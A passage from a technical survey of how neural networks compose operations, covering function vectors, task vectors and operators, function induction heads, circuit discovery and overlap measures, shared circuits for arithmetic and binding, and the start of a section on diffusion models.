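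Buzeta and colleagues had shuffled both lists during text training, but this could not discourage the use of order, because a network can find an object's position in the first list however the objects are arranged. In a picture, an object can appear anywhere, so they suggest that position stops being a useful link and the network has to use content. They did not test this explanation separately.

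Images also turn into many more tokens than short lists do, so the network may just have benefited from longer inputs. As a control, the researchers inserted 100 meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text. This raised accuracy on longer lists from 37.2% to 57.5%, but the networks still relied mostly on order. The image-trained networks had trained on this padded text before they trained on images, so it is fairer to compare their 69.5% accuracy with 57.5%, which makes the gain 12 points instead of 32. Some of that gain may come from other training, including an easier task in which the network only had to match colours with shapes.

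Published models show a shift in the same direction. Buzeta and colleagues compared how strongly content and order controlled the answers in text and image versions of three generations of Qwen. From the text version to the version with images, the ratio of content to order rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. Only the last difference is large, and the two versions of each model may differ in more than their exposure to images.

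## Extracting the vector for a function and combining it with others

The examples in a prompt can show a model which function to apply without naming it. To answer "light" after "hot: cold, up: down, day: night, dark:", a language model has to work out from three examples that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models carry this information in a vector, which they called a function vector. The researchers could extract this vector and add it to a prompt with no examples. Adding the vectors for two simple functions might make a model carry out a more complex one.

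### The extraction procedure

Todd and colleagues extract a function vector in five steps:

1. Write many prompts with examples of a task, and keep those that the model completes correctly. Record the output of every attention head at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "night". The examples no longer show a consistent function, and the model does worse.
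3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but patch in one head's average output from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head on many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for the task of interest.

If *A* is the set of chosen heads and ā(*h*, *t*) is the average output of head *h* on task *t*, the function vector is

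v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads h in A

The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks with no examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. They counted only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the vector added.

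The vector for a function seems to do more than raise the scores of suitable answers. The country-capital vector does favour words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when read through the logit lens. To test whether this explains its effect, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favour the same top 100 words. The substitute reached 58% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83% for the real vector, but only 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%. Favouring likely answers therefore explains much of the effect for capitals but very little for antonyms. The vectors also stop working when researchers add them in late layers, so they seem to trigger a computation that the later layers carry out.

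### Building Last-Capital from three other vectors

Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", First-Copy should return Italy, First-Capital should return Rome, and Last-Copy should return France. Todd and colleagues used the vectors for these three tasks to build one for Last-Capital, which should return Paris:

Last-Capital ≈ First-Capital + Last-Copy − First-Copy

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part that selects a word and a part that determines what to do with it:

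(first + capital) + (last + copy) − (first + copy) = last + capital

They tried the same arithmetic on eight tasks in GPT-J. The next table compares the vector built this way with one extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with an ordinary ten-example prompt.

| Task, applied to the last word | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Built vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
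| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The built vector beat the extracted one on every task except translation, and on three tasks it beat prompting with the ten examples. But it failed almost completely on antonyms and translation, and on past tenses and plurals it fell far short of what the model could do with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes depend on one mechanism finding a word in the prompt and a separate one transforming it. A vector could then trigger both without the two parts interfering.

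The successes show that the model represents the choice of word and the choice of transformation separately enough for researchers to recombine them. They don't show the order in which the model applies the two. It might select France first and then find its capital, or it might retrieve the capitals of all five countries and then select the last one. Both would give Paris. Replacing the model's internal representation of France with that of Spain, as the Dallas test did with Texas and California, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

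### Applying one function to another's output

Selecting a word and transforming it are different kinds of steps, so the model can hardly mix up their order. The order matters more when both functions transform their input. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's task of adding 100 and then doubling, 922 becomes 2,044, whereas doubling first gives 1,944. A sum of two function vectors is the same in either order, so it doesn't specify which of these to compute. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) makes the same point about steering vectors, which researchers add to change a model's behaviour.

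Most attempts to combine two transformations avoid this problem by using functions whose order makes no difference. For example, taking the opposite of "bogus" and then translating it into Spanish gives the same word as translating first. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs of this kind on Llama 3 8B in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025). For each task, they used ten examples to train a vector that makes the model give the right answers when added at layer 4, rather than extracting a vector from attention heads. They then added two of these vectors and compared the sum with a vector trained directly on the combined task.

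| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 32% | 55% |
| Antonym in German | 24% | 55% |
| Synonym in French | 64% | 77% |
| Synonym in German | 60% | 78% |

The sums worked on many words, although the results varied a lot between runs. The higher scores on the synonym tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that ignored the synonym vector and only translated could often be right. For example, the French for a synonym of "big" may well be the French for "big". On the antonym tasks, where translation alone would give the opposite of the right answer, the sum reached about half the accuracy of the trained vector.

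Another way to combine functions is to replace vectors with matrices. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) represents each function as a conceptor, a matrix that keeps some directions of the internal state and weakens others. It combines two conceptors with a mathematical version of AND. On three combined tasks in GPT-J, combining conceptors worked better than averaging two vectors. For antonyms and French, it also outperformed a vector computed from examples of the combined task.

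These experiments show that two functions can influence an answer together. As with Austin, the model might just add up two heuristics, here one for opposites and one for French words.

### A learned "+1" after ordinary addition

Better evidence for two steps in sequence comes from tasks where the model already knows the first step and has to learn the second from the prompt. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou et al., 2024) gave Llama 2 70B familiar tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and changed them by a fixed rule. The model learned the new task from examples and scored above 80% when the rule changed the answers, but it stayed near or below chance when the rule changed the text of the reviews, although a simple classifier could learn something from the same examples. These results come only from the model's answers, but they are what we would expect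 if the model performs the familiar task and adds a step at the end, since altered reviews block the familiar task from the start.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, looked inside models for such an added step. They used off-by-one addition, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the right continuation is 7. All six models they tested learned this from examples, and the best were nearly perfect after eight. Path patching in Gemma 2 9B led to this account:

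1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model prepares the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3, and heads that attend to the previous token register the mismatch there.
2. At the last equals sign, heads in later layers attend to the answers in the examples and bring in "+1". Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads, because they work like induction heads but carry a function instead of a token.
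3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with the ordinary answer, 6, to give 7.

To test the second step, the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a run on ordinary addition. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The function induction heads are therefore needed for the extra step but not for the ordinary sum.

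Nine heads together produced the "+1", and no single head produced all of it. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the next number, another lowered the score of the number below, a third raised the scores of all larger digits, and a fourth lowered the score of the number itself. The second step is thus a set of partial rules that together make up the function, much like the heuristics in the arithmetic circuits described earlier.

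The heads' location also helps explain how the model gets the order right. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while all the heads that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors are before layer 20. A late head can act on a sum that earlier layers have already computed, so the network's depth determines the order of the operations, which adding two vectors does not specify.

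Ye and colleagues left the test incomplete because they did not change the ordinary sum itself. If the account is right, replacing an internal sum of 6 with 8 should change the answer from 7 to 9. Their circuit reproduces the model's behaviour imperfectly, and they studied only second steps that involve a shift.

The same heads help with some other shifting tasks, such as moving each letter two places along the alphabet. They also play a role in base-8 addition, but there Gemma 2 9B picked up "+2" from the examples without picking up the condition for using it. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, which is 2 more than the ordinary answer of 41. Some sums, like this one, need a change only in the last digit, but many need no change and others need a change in both digits. The researchers tested 100 sums of each of the three types. When no change was needed, the model gave the ordinary answer 93 times.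 When only the last digit had to change, it was right 14 times and gave the ordinary answer 83 times. When both digits had to change, it changed both only 16 times.

### Why examples add up and a single vector can fall short

Addition works much better for several examples of one function than for two different functions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to the question and one example, and extracted a function vector vᵢ for each example in this way. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum:

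v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depended only on an example's place in the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and they recovered most of the real vectors' effect on new prompts.

The vector is nearly a sum of the examples' contributions, but how much each example counts depends on the rest of the prompt. For instance, "A: A" fits both copying and capitalising, whereas "b: B" fits only capitalising. In prompts that mixed the two kinds, the heads that form the function vector attended more to the unambiguous examples, and this difference grew when examples could attend to earlier ones.

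In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) infer a limitation from the same additive picture. They studied task vectors, which are closely related to function vectors. A task vector is the model's whole state at the last token of a prompt with examples. Researchers copy it into the corresponding position in a prompt without examples. Dong and colleagues propose that the vector acts like a single example made by blending the real ones.

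In a simplified transformer whose attention does not use softmax, one example lets the model apply only a rank-one matrix, W = u vᵀ. Since Wx = u(v · x), every output is a multiple of *u*. If the task works in both directions, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", the matrix must satisfy both y = Wx and x = Wy for a pair of words *x* and *y*. Both are then multiples of *u*, so x = cy for some number *c*, and y = Wx = cWy = cx = c²y. Therefore *c* is 1 or −1, and the matrix can copy its input or reverse its sign but cannot swap two words in general.

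Llama 7B behaved much as this predicts:

| Task | Task vector, first direction | Task vector, second direction | Task vector, both directions mixed | Ten examples, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| "Go" and "going" | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |

For letters, the model usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, at 98% and 73%, and the theory allows for both if opposites are roughly each other's negatives. The proof covers only the simplified transformer. A real model has nonlinear layers that could give one vector different effects on different inputs, so the results in Llama support the explanation without proving it.

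This limitation is one reason to look for richer descriptions of a function. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived what examples do to a single attention head. Let **u** be the head's output, and **u′** what it would be if the head ignored the examples and shared all its attention among the other tokens. Then

**u** = w**u′** + **b**

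where *w* is the share of attention that remains on the other tokens, and **b** is what the head copies from the examples. If the head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, *w* is 0.3. A function vector supplies something like **b**, but it leaves **u′** at full strength. A task operator stores both *w* and **b** for every head, averaged over many questions, and uses them to scale and shift the heads' outputs on a prompt without examples.

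The equation is exact for any one prompt, but the averages are an approximation. Across four models and eight tasks, from translation to mathematical reasoning, task operators did better overall than function vectors, task vectors and conceptors. Operators that multiply could in principle also preserve the order in which they are applied, because w₂(w₁**u** + **b**₁) + **b**₂ generally differs from w₁(w₂**u** + **b**₂) + **b**₁. Xiong and colleagues combined operators by averaging them over batches of examples of the same task, which does not test this.

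### How much of the function a vector captures

A function vector may also carry information about the prompt it came from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors cluster more by question format than by concept. Vectors from prompts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. A different set of heads represented the concept more consistently across formats. Adding two function vectors may therefore also mix information about format, which could be one reason some combinations fail.

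In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that represent a task the same way whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. They found "lexical task heads", whose outputs describe the task in words when read through the logit lens. One such head gives "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is", and another gives "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples across 17 tasks. The definition is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words matches a prepared list in at least 10% of the prompts.

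Yang and colleagues found stronger support through patching. They took the heads' average outputs from instructions or from examples and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks other parts of the model account for most of the performance.

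How well a task vector works also depends on which token it is extracted from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe could identify the task at almost any token in Gemma 3 models, but task vectors worked well only when they came from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before the answer. On two counting tasks, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with examples. When a task required the model to track changes or chain several subtasks, the task information was spread over more tokens. A single vector is therefore most likely to miss some of that information in the tasks where composition matters most.

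Negation is a test from ordinary language, because a model must find a word such as "not" and then work out which part of the sentence it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) applied function vectors and task vectors to negated sentences with new combinations of words, using only sentences that GPT-J or Qwen3 4B could handle with ten examples. The vectors reached 80% to 90% accuracy at finding the negation word, but no more than about 50% at finding its scope. The scope task often requires several words of output, but the vectors also did poorly when the model only had to name the last word in the scope. Success on the easier task may not require much understanding of negation, since both models scored slightly below a simple baseline of 64.7% on it when given ten examples.

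### The same arithmetic on parameters

Researchers can also do this arithmetic on a network's parameters. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained small networks so that they could learn any function from a certain family in one or a few further training steps. Each function in the simplest family produces sequences that alternate between two numbers, A and B. After a network had learned a function, they treated all its parameters as one long vector θ, and calculated

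θ(A=1, B=5) + θ(A=2, B=6) − θ(A=2, B=5)

The resulting network should alternate between 1 and 6, a function no network had been trained on. Tenenbaum and McCoy compared the sequences the networks produced with the correct ones, using a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 1.00 over 100 such combinations in each of ten transformers.

Harder families of functions gave less regular results. In one family, a function also determines how many filler tokens follow each number. LSTM networks scored only 0.35 on this family when the arithmetic used the first number's filler count and the total count. Several scored much higher when the arithmetic used each number's count separately. Choosing the best of three descriptions for each network raised the average to 0.83. A failed analogy may mean that researchers divided the function into different parts than the network did.

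This arithmetic recombines features of a function, as in Last-Capital, but it does not apply one function to another's output, because the functions in these families take no input. Changes in larger language models are also nearly additive, perhaps because they have little to do with each other. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) uses "task vector" in another sense, for the change that further training on a task makes to a model's parameters. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, combining two such changes departed from simple addition by 0.4% for unrelated tasks, 2.5% for code and mathematics, and 8.5% for code and safety. An operation that uses another's result must interact with it, so operations whose effects simply add may be running in parallel.

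## Testing whether different tasks share a circuit

Composition is most useful to a network if one mechanism can carry out an operation in many tasks, as the adding module in *Assign and Add* did for numbers and variables. To look for such reuse in larger models, researchers find the circuits for several tasks and compare them. A comparison can support three claims:

- The circuits contain the same components.
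- Those components do the same job in each task.
- Researchers can recombine parts of the circuits to produce another behaviour.

Two tasks may use the same MLP layer for different purposes, and a component that does the same job in both may still fail when its input comes from an unfamiliar source. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that the tasks use the same component, that it does the same job in both, and that it can handle input from new sources.

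### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Researchers treat the model as a graph in which an edge runs from each head or MLP layer to every later one that can receive its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time is slow. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a faster method, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once.

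The method needs pairs of prompts, such as the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". It also needs a loss that is low when the model prefers "are" to "is". The score of the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∇ᵥL measures how quickly the loss changes as the input to *v* changes. If corruption moves the output of *u* by 2 units in a direction where the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. One forward run on each prompt and one backward run on the clean prompt give the scores for all the edges.

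This estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate. If the loss is flat near the clean prompt but rises further away, an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points (five in practice) between the corrupted and clean inputs.

The next step is to choose a cut-off. Researchers may keep the *n* edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, or build up the circuit greedily. They then delete any component with no remaining path from the input or to the output. To test the result, they run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

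faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where *m* is the circuit's performance, and *b* and *b*′ are the full model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 logits above "is" on the clean prompt and 2 below it on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores "are" 3.1 above "is" has a faithfulness of 5.1/6 = 0.85, the level that Hanna and colleagues aimed for with 1% to 2% of the edges.

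### What an overlap score means

A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components (such as attention heads and MLP layers) in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, if the circuits for two tasks have six components each and share four, they contain eight different components in total, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5.

Two random sets of six would have 6 × 6/30 = 1.2 components in common on average, and an average index of about 0.12. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the probability of four or more in common is

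[C(6, 4) C(24, 2) + C(6, 5) C(24, 1) + C(6, 6)] / C(30, 6) = 4,285 / 593,775 ≈ 0.7%

The overlap is therefore unlikely to be an accident if every component is equally likely to be in a circuit, as this calculation assumes. But some components may be needed for every task. If three of the four shared components are MLP layers of this kind, excluding them leaves 27 components in the model and three in each circuit, one of which is shared. Two random sets of three would share at least one component 31% of the time, so the overlap would no longer be evidence of a special link between the two tasks.

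In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built a separate circuit for each prompt from the top 10% of components, then measured what share of each circuit's components recurred in at least half the task's prompts. The median share was 88.6% for circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% for circuits built from single neurons.

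Circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) were stable but not specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer without sharing any operation.

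The overlap also depends on how researchers find the circuits. When two scoring methods were applied to the same task, the circuits they found overlapped with an average index of 0.23. When one of those methods was applied to different tasks, the index was higher, at 0.56. Researchers should therefore use the same method for both tasks and include unrelated tasks as a baseline.

Overlap between smaller units can still be informative. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each format, they selected the most important 1% of MLP neurons.

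| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets that each contain 1% of the neurons would have an index of about 0.005, so all three overlaps are well above chance. Models with more overlap in English were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). When a model made little use of the digit circuit on a problem written in words, its answer was nearly always wrong, but heavy use did not guarantee a right answer. The digit circuit therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for most of these problems. De Varda and colleagues point out that the overlap does not show what the shared neurons compute.

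### The same heads for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives better evidence that shared components do the same job. It examines two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model has to name the recipient of a gift, as in the earlier example with Juana and Kristi. The prompt mentions Matthew and Robert together, then ends with "Robert gave a ring to". In the second, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

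In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to direct the attention of later heads, called mover heads, away from "Robert", so the mover heads attend to "Matthew" and copy it into the output. In the colour task, the model also detects a repeated word, "pencil", and mover heads copy the answer. However, a different group of heads directs the mover heads' attention towards the answer rather than away from a wrong one.

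The colour and name circuits had 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) belonged to both. Merullo and colleagues traced paths only between attention heads, so MLP layers that every task needs could not inflate this figure. They also examined a task in which the model has to choose a later year. Of the 18 components in that task's circuit, only four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit.

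The colour task allowed a further test because the model did badly at it. It always chose one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with another head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

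The rise in accuracy alone is not strong evidence, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Changing only the head that lowers scores raised accuracy to 78.1%, so accuracy could improve without the rest of the circuit. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and their effect on later heads is more informative. On questions the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues had predicted both effects from the name task. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads can therefore do the same job in both tasks, although the model did not use it effectively for colours without the intervention.

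### When overlapping circuits fail to transfer

Running one task's circuit on another task and measuring its faithfulness there is a more direct test of sharing than measuring overlap. Hanna and colleagues did this for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Overlap and transfer were strongly correlated (r = 0.86), but moderate overlap predicted transfer poorly. The circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it do other tasks.

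Whether two tasks share a circuit also depends on the connections, or edges, between components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 12B, circuits for different tasks shared far more components than edges. The same attention heads and MLP layers can therefore belong to circuits that route information differently.

Circuits can even fail to transfer between versions of one task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants, such as stories with two people versus three, or active versus passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither did. Rai and colleagues counted any drop in faithfulness larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small,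 but others were large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. This fits earlier evidence that models use several binding mechanisms.

Edge overlap hardly distinguished the pairs of circuits that transferred from those that didn't. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.45 when neither did. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.03.

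A circuit can also work on two tasks without containing a mechanism common to both. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from a mixture of addition and list-recall questions in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall. But the circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on recall, and the one extracted from recall alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in only one of the two single-task circuits, so the search had mostly combined two separate mechanisms.

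Transfer can succeed even when two tasks don't share the circuit that makes the judgement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that if both tasks require a yes or no, the circuit they share may only turn a finished judgement into one of those words. Comparing tasks with different kinds of answer avoids this problem.

The same heads may also work differently when the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same facts about arrows between three points, then asked either whether A led to C through B or whether an arrow ran directly from A to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small change to one head affected a later head more than twice as strongly under the second instruction.

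In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, researchers edited an early internal state so that the model read a different fact, while the written instruction stayed the same. Later heads then responded more to the new fact. One could say that these heads changed jobs, or that their job was always to use whichever fact the task requires. Yang and colleagues, who studied lexical task heads, also warn that a head may produce different outputs in different tasks. Researchers should therefore say exactly what a shared component is supposed to compute before they test for it.

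### Combining circuits for editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested whether circuits can be recombined by merging them. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to perform ten string operations. Given "A B C", for example, "repeat" should return "A B C A B C", "reverse" "C B A", and "echo" "A B C C". For each operation, they searched for a small set of neuron activations that could reproduce the model's output with all other activations replaced by averages.

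They first ran each circuit on the other operations. The circuit for copying a string had a faithfulness of 0.64 on "swap", which exchanges the first and last items, but only 0.01 on the items where the two operations should give different outputs. The higher score came from the middle of the string, which both operations leave unchanged.

The researchers then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. Merging "swap" and "reverse" gave 33% accuracy on "shift", which moves the first item to the end, but it also reduced accuracy on "reverse" from 96% to 45%.

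The result for "echo" shows that merging two circuits can produce one that performs a task neither could do alone. Repeating and reversing "A B C" gives "C B A C B A" in either order, which is not the output of "echo", so the merged circuit is not composing the two operations as *g*(*f*(*x*)). The full model had also learned "echo", so the merged circuit may simply have contained enough of the existing "echo" circuit. To check this, researchers could remove the "echo" circuit's neurons from the merged circuit, except for those needed to repeat and reverse, and see whether it can still perform "echo".

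### Counting down to the end of a sequence

Large models may reuse smaller mechanisms, or subcircuits, within otherwise different circuits. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They then patched in the internal state from a request for a shorter sentence. The score of the required last word rose sharply where the shorter sentence should end, but only when they patched at layers 4 to 18.

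Three heads in layer 18 read the target length. One has its strongest output fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third is strongest just before the end. Together they estimate how much of the sentence remains.

The model can also infer an unstated length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will be equally long. Dunefsky and colleagues changed the predicted length by patching the marks that close the first two strings. The heads compare the target length with the current position using a geometric pattern. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had already found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps the model break lines at a fixed width.

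To look for other uses of the subcircuit, Dunefsky and colleagues made probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on ordinary text and conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, file codes and table cells. This suggests that the subcircuit is useful in many tasks, but the evidence comes from decoding, and the researchers selected the examples. A stronger test would be to remove the three heads and check whether the model misjudges where a tweet or a table cell ends.

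### Adding months with ordinary arithmetic

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies addition in Llama 3.1 8B in more detail than Goodfire's case study, mentioned earlier, and provides stronger causal evidence. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model appears to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than move around a circle of 12 months as small networks do in modular addition. It seems to use the same adding mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

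One way to test whether two tasks share a circuit is to copy part of the model's internal state from one task into the other. If they share a circuit, copying part of the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly. Swaps into questions about weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

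In the other direction, the researchers copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem. If that state holds the sum of 8 and 6, the model should then answer 14. Swaps of this kind gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, including some where the model added 100 and answered 114, and never produced a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also led to different numbers. The state therefore held the sum rather than the finished answer.

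The swaps also helped explain the model's mistakes. The model gave the wrong month for 20 months after October, but its state from that question could still produce 30 in an addition problem. Of the swaps from month questions it had answered incorrectly, 63% likewise produced the correct sum. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that the researchers identified for the weekday, month and hour tasks were among these 28.

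These neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Removing the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums shifted probability towards neighbouring answers. Each group therefore supplies only part of the answer, as a heuristic would, but all the groups follow the same regular scheme. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, only on questions that count forwards, and did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

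### Tests that would establish functional reuse

To show that two tasks reuse an operation, and not just the components that happen to contain it, researchers could combine the best parts of these studies:

1. State what the common part computes. Choose two tasks that need this operation but have different kinds of answer, plus an unrelated task for comparison.
2. Remove the common part. Both tasks should suffer more than the unrelated one, and more than they do when researchers remove a random part of the same size and type.
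3. Swap the operation's result between the tasks in both directions, as Feucht and colleagues did. Each answer should change to the one that the new value requires.
4. Run each task's circuit with the common part taken from the other task's circuit. Score it only where the tasks require different outputs, so that it gets no credit for answers that coincide.
5. Predict what will happen in a task that played no role in finding the common part.

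For the last test, a prompt could introduce a calendar with ten invented months. If the model uses its ordinary adding mechanism to find the month six months after the eighth, it should compute 14 internally and then convert that to the fourth month. Copying in the internal state from the prompt "9 + 8 =" should then make it name the seventh month instead. Removing the 28 neurons should spoil its answers about the calendar but have little effect on its ability to name the recipient of a gift.

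## Finding how diffusion models combine concepts

A prompt for a red house on the left and a blue car on the right requires an image generator to combine several concepts in a particular way, possibly one that no training image showed. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. The whole picture changes at every step, so researchers can study when a model combines concepts as well as where in the network it does so.

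### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images, from a little to enough to hide the image completely. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and usually a condition, such as a text prompt, and learns to predict the clean image. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average, which looks blurred when the noise is strong.

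The prediction also gives the score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability fastest. If *x* is the noisy image, *c* the condition, σ the strength of the noise and D(*x*, *c*) the predicted clean image, then

s(x | c) = ∇ log p(x | c) = (D(x, c) − x) / σ²

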